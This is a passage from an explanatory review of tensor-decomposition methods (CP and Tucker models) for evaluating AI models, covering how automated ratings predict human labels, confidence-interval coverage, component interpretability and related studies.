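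They used ten components throughout because models with ten predicted reasonably well on all three. Predictions soon stop improving as components are added, and each extra component widens the confidence intervals because it adds another weight to estimate from the human labels.

The method predicted held-out human labels better than three alternatives that use human labels alone. The first gives each model a single score, the second is an item response model with separate weights for each prompt, and the third, tested only on the Arena votes, derives the prompt weights from a language model. Because only the tensor method uses the automated ratings, this comparison is better evidence for the value of those ratings than for the value of the CP structure. The item response model also did well on Gecko once it had plenty of labels, since Gecko has many human comparisons for each prompt.

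With 10% of the human labels, Gecko has fewer than two per prompt and BigGen Bench fewer than one for every two prompts. These labels were enough to distinguish some models within narrow categories. On Gecko, for instance, the image generator Imagen was clearly worse than SDXL on prompts that test adding up objects, but the data could not distinguish the two on prompts that test composition. The adding-up category has only 11 prompts and would have about 20 human labels, so the result depends mostly on labels from other categories and on the assumption that people weigh the ten components the same way everywhere.

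The method can also predict how people would rate a model that has no human labels. The researchers left out each model's human labels in turn, estimated its weights from the automated ratings, and predicted its average grade or win rate. The predictions were close to the true values on all three datasets and usually identified the winner of a pair correctly.

### What the intervals leave out

The standard intervals do not account for errors in the weights from the first stage. This has little effect when human labels are scarce, because the uncertainty about γ_0 dominates. As human labels accumulate, the intervals narrow, but the estimate still contains the first stage's errors. In simulations with 100 prompts and 100 human labels, 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With 500 of each, they contained it between 85% and 92% of the time, depending on the number of automated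 ratings.

A bootstrap that simulates new labels and refits both stages brought coverage back to between 93% and 99% and made the intervals 15% to 24% wider. It worked less well for covering every model and prompt at once, and in the hardest setting all the intervals were correct together only 64% of the time.

Using all the human votes, Maia Polo and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, is significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of the Arena prompts. If the 95% intervals were accurate, two equally good models would differ significantly on 5% of prompts by chance, or 2.5% in each direction. If the true coverage were 85%, the chance rate would be 7.5% in each direction, close to the reported 7.8%. The paper warns that the intervals may be too narrow here.

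### Ten components for four models

Maia Polo and colleagues chose CP partly for its uniqueness, and they prove that their model determines its factors under certain conditions. They don't impose those conditions when fitting, because doing so "offers no practical benefit" for prediction. They also don't name the ten components.

The data would give such names little support. Gecko has four image generators, so their weights on the ten components span at most four dimensions, and the components can't be ten independent abilities of the generators. A Tucker model could have at most four components in the generator mode. Kruskal's condition could also only just be met: ten components require k-ranks that total at least 22, and with four generators and eight automated raters, the total in the first stage is at most 4 + 10 + 8 = 22.

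The paper interprets the prompts to some extent by measuring whether those in a category have similar weights, meaning that their ten-number profiles lie close to a single line. Small categories will score higher on this measure by chance, since one line fits a few profiles more easily than many. On Gecko, the five most cohesive categories have 6 to 11 prompts, and the five least cohesive reported have 19 to 100.

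BigGen Bench allows a fairer comparison because the reported tasks all have ten prompts. When the researchers shuffled prompts between tasks, the random groups were almost never as cohesive as the five most cohesive tasks, which include multi-step reasoning. But they were often as cohesive as the "honesty" task (p = 0.73). So only some of the labels people give to prompts correspond to a pattern in the ratings.

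The researchers tried to predict the gap between Llama and Gemini on the Arena prompts from eleven tags, including mathematics, creative writing and code. Together, the tags explain only 1.1% of the variation in the gap. Either the models' strengths and weaknesses vary from prompt to prompt in ways that hardly follow the usual categories, or much of the variation is estimation error.

### No plain Tucker fit found

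Searches of arXiv found no study that fits a plain Tucker model to scores by model, benchmark and item. One may exist elsewhere, but the gap makes sense because items nested in benchmarks don't form a true third mode. The 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* lists training, adaptation, inference, compression and interpretability among its subjects, but not evaluation.

The searches did find some closely related work. *CollabEval* (2026) applies matrix completion to model evaluation, which is the two-way version of the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) uses both Tucker and CP to measure a model's uncertainty, but on tensors built from language models' responses. It describes CP as more robust because Tucker's many parameters can make Tucker sensitive to noise.

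The closest related work that fits a Tucker-type model to performance scores is about tuning. In *Automating Data Science Pipelines with Tensor Completion*, Pakala, Graw and colleagues (2024) predict how well a machine learning method will perform under untried settings. One of their tensors has 4,158 cells for a simple classifier on one dataset, with a mode for each of five settings, such as the number of neighbours it uses and the distance measure. They computed every cell, hid most of them, and tried to recover the hidden ones with several methods, including CP and TuckER, a completion method based on Tucker decomposition.

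These data suit a tensor model well because the design is fully crossed. Many of the settings are also ordered, and neighbouring values tend to give similar scores, so Pakala and colleagues use a version of CP that keeps neighbouring weights close. This constraint would make no sense for benchmarks or AI models, which have no natural order.

### Modes, losses and aims

The four applications differ in their data and in how they treat errors, but they have similar aims.

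| Study | Modes | Crossed? | Treatment of errors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Models, datasets, attributes, buckets | Partly | No likelihood | Predict missing scores |
| Pakala and colleagues | Settings of a learning method | Yes | Squared error | Predict missing scores |
| Li and colleagues | Models, categories | Yes | Likelihood for votes | Estimate gaps and win rates |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Models, prompts, raters | Yes | Likelihood for ordered grades | Predict human ratings |

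Maia Polo and colleagues avoid nested items by using a single collection of prompts as one mode and raters as the third, so no prompt needs a counterpart in another benchmark. A crossed design can still have many empty cells. Each Arena prompt has answers from only two of the ten models, so the estimates for the other eight come entirely from the low-rank structure.

Two of the studies use a likelihood to analyse single votes or grades, for which least squares is least suitable. The other two analyse scores already averaged over many examples, which suit least squares better. But the noise in Ye and colleagues' scores is still uneven, because their buckets differ greatly in size and one contains only 49 test examples.

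Li and colleagues mention reasoning, coding and instruction following as plausible factors, but they estimate only score gaps and win probabilities, which don't change when the factors are rotated. Neither they nor Maia Polo and colleagues check whether the factors found in one set of models reappear in another, since their purposes don't require it.

The translated mathematics problems of Dhar and colleagues would suit such a check. An analyst could split the AI models into two halves, keeping related models in the same half, then fit a Tucker model with a likelihood for right and wrong answers to each half and see whether the same item and language components appear in both.
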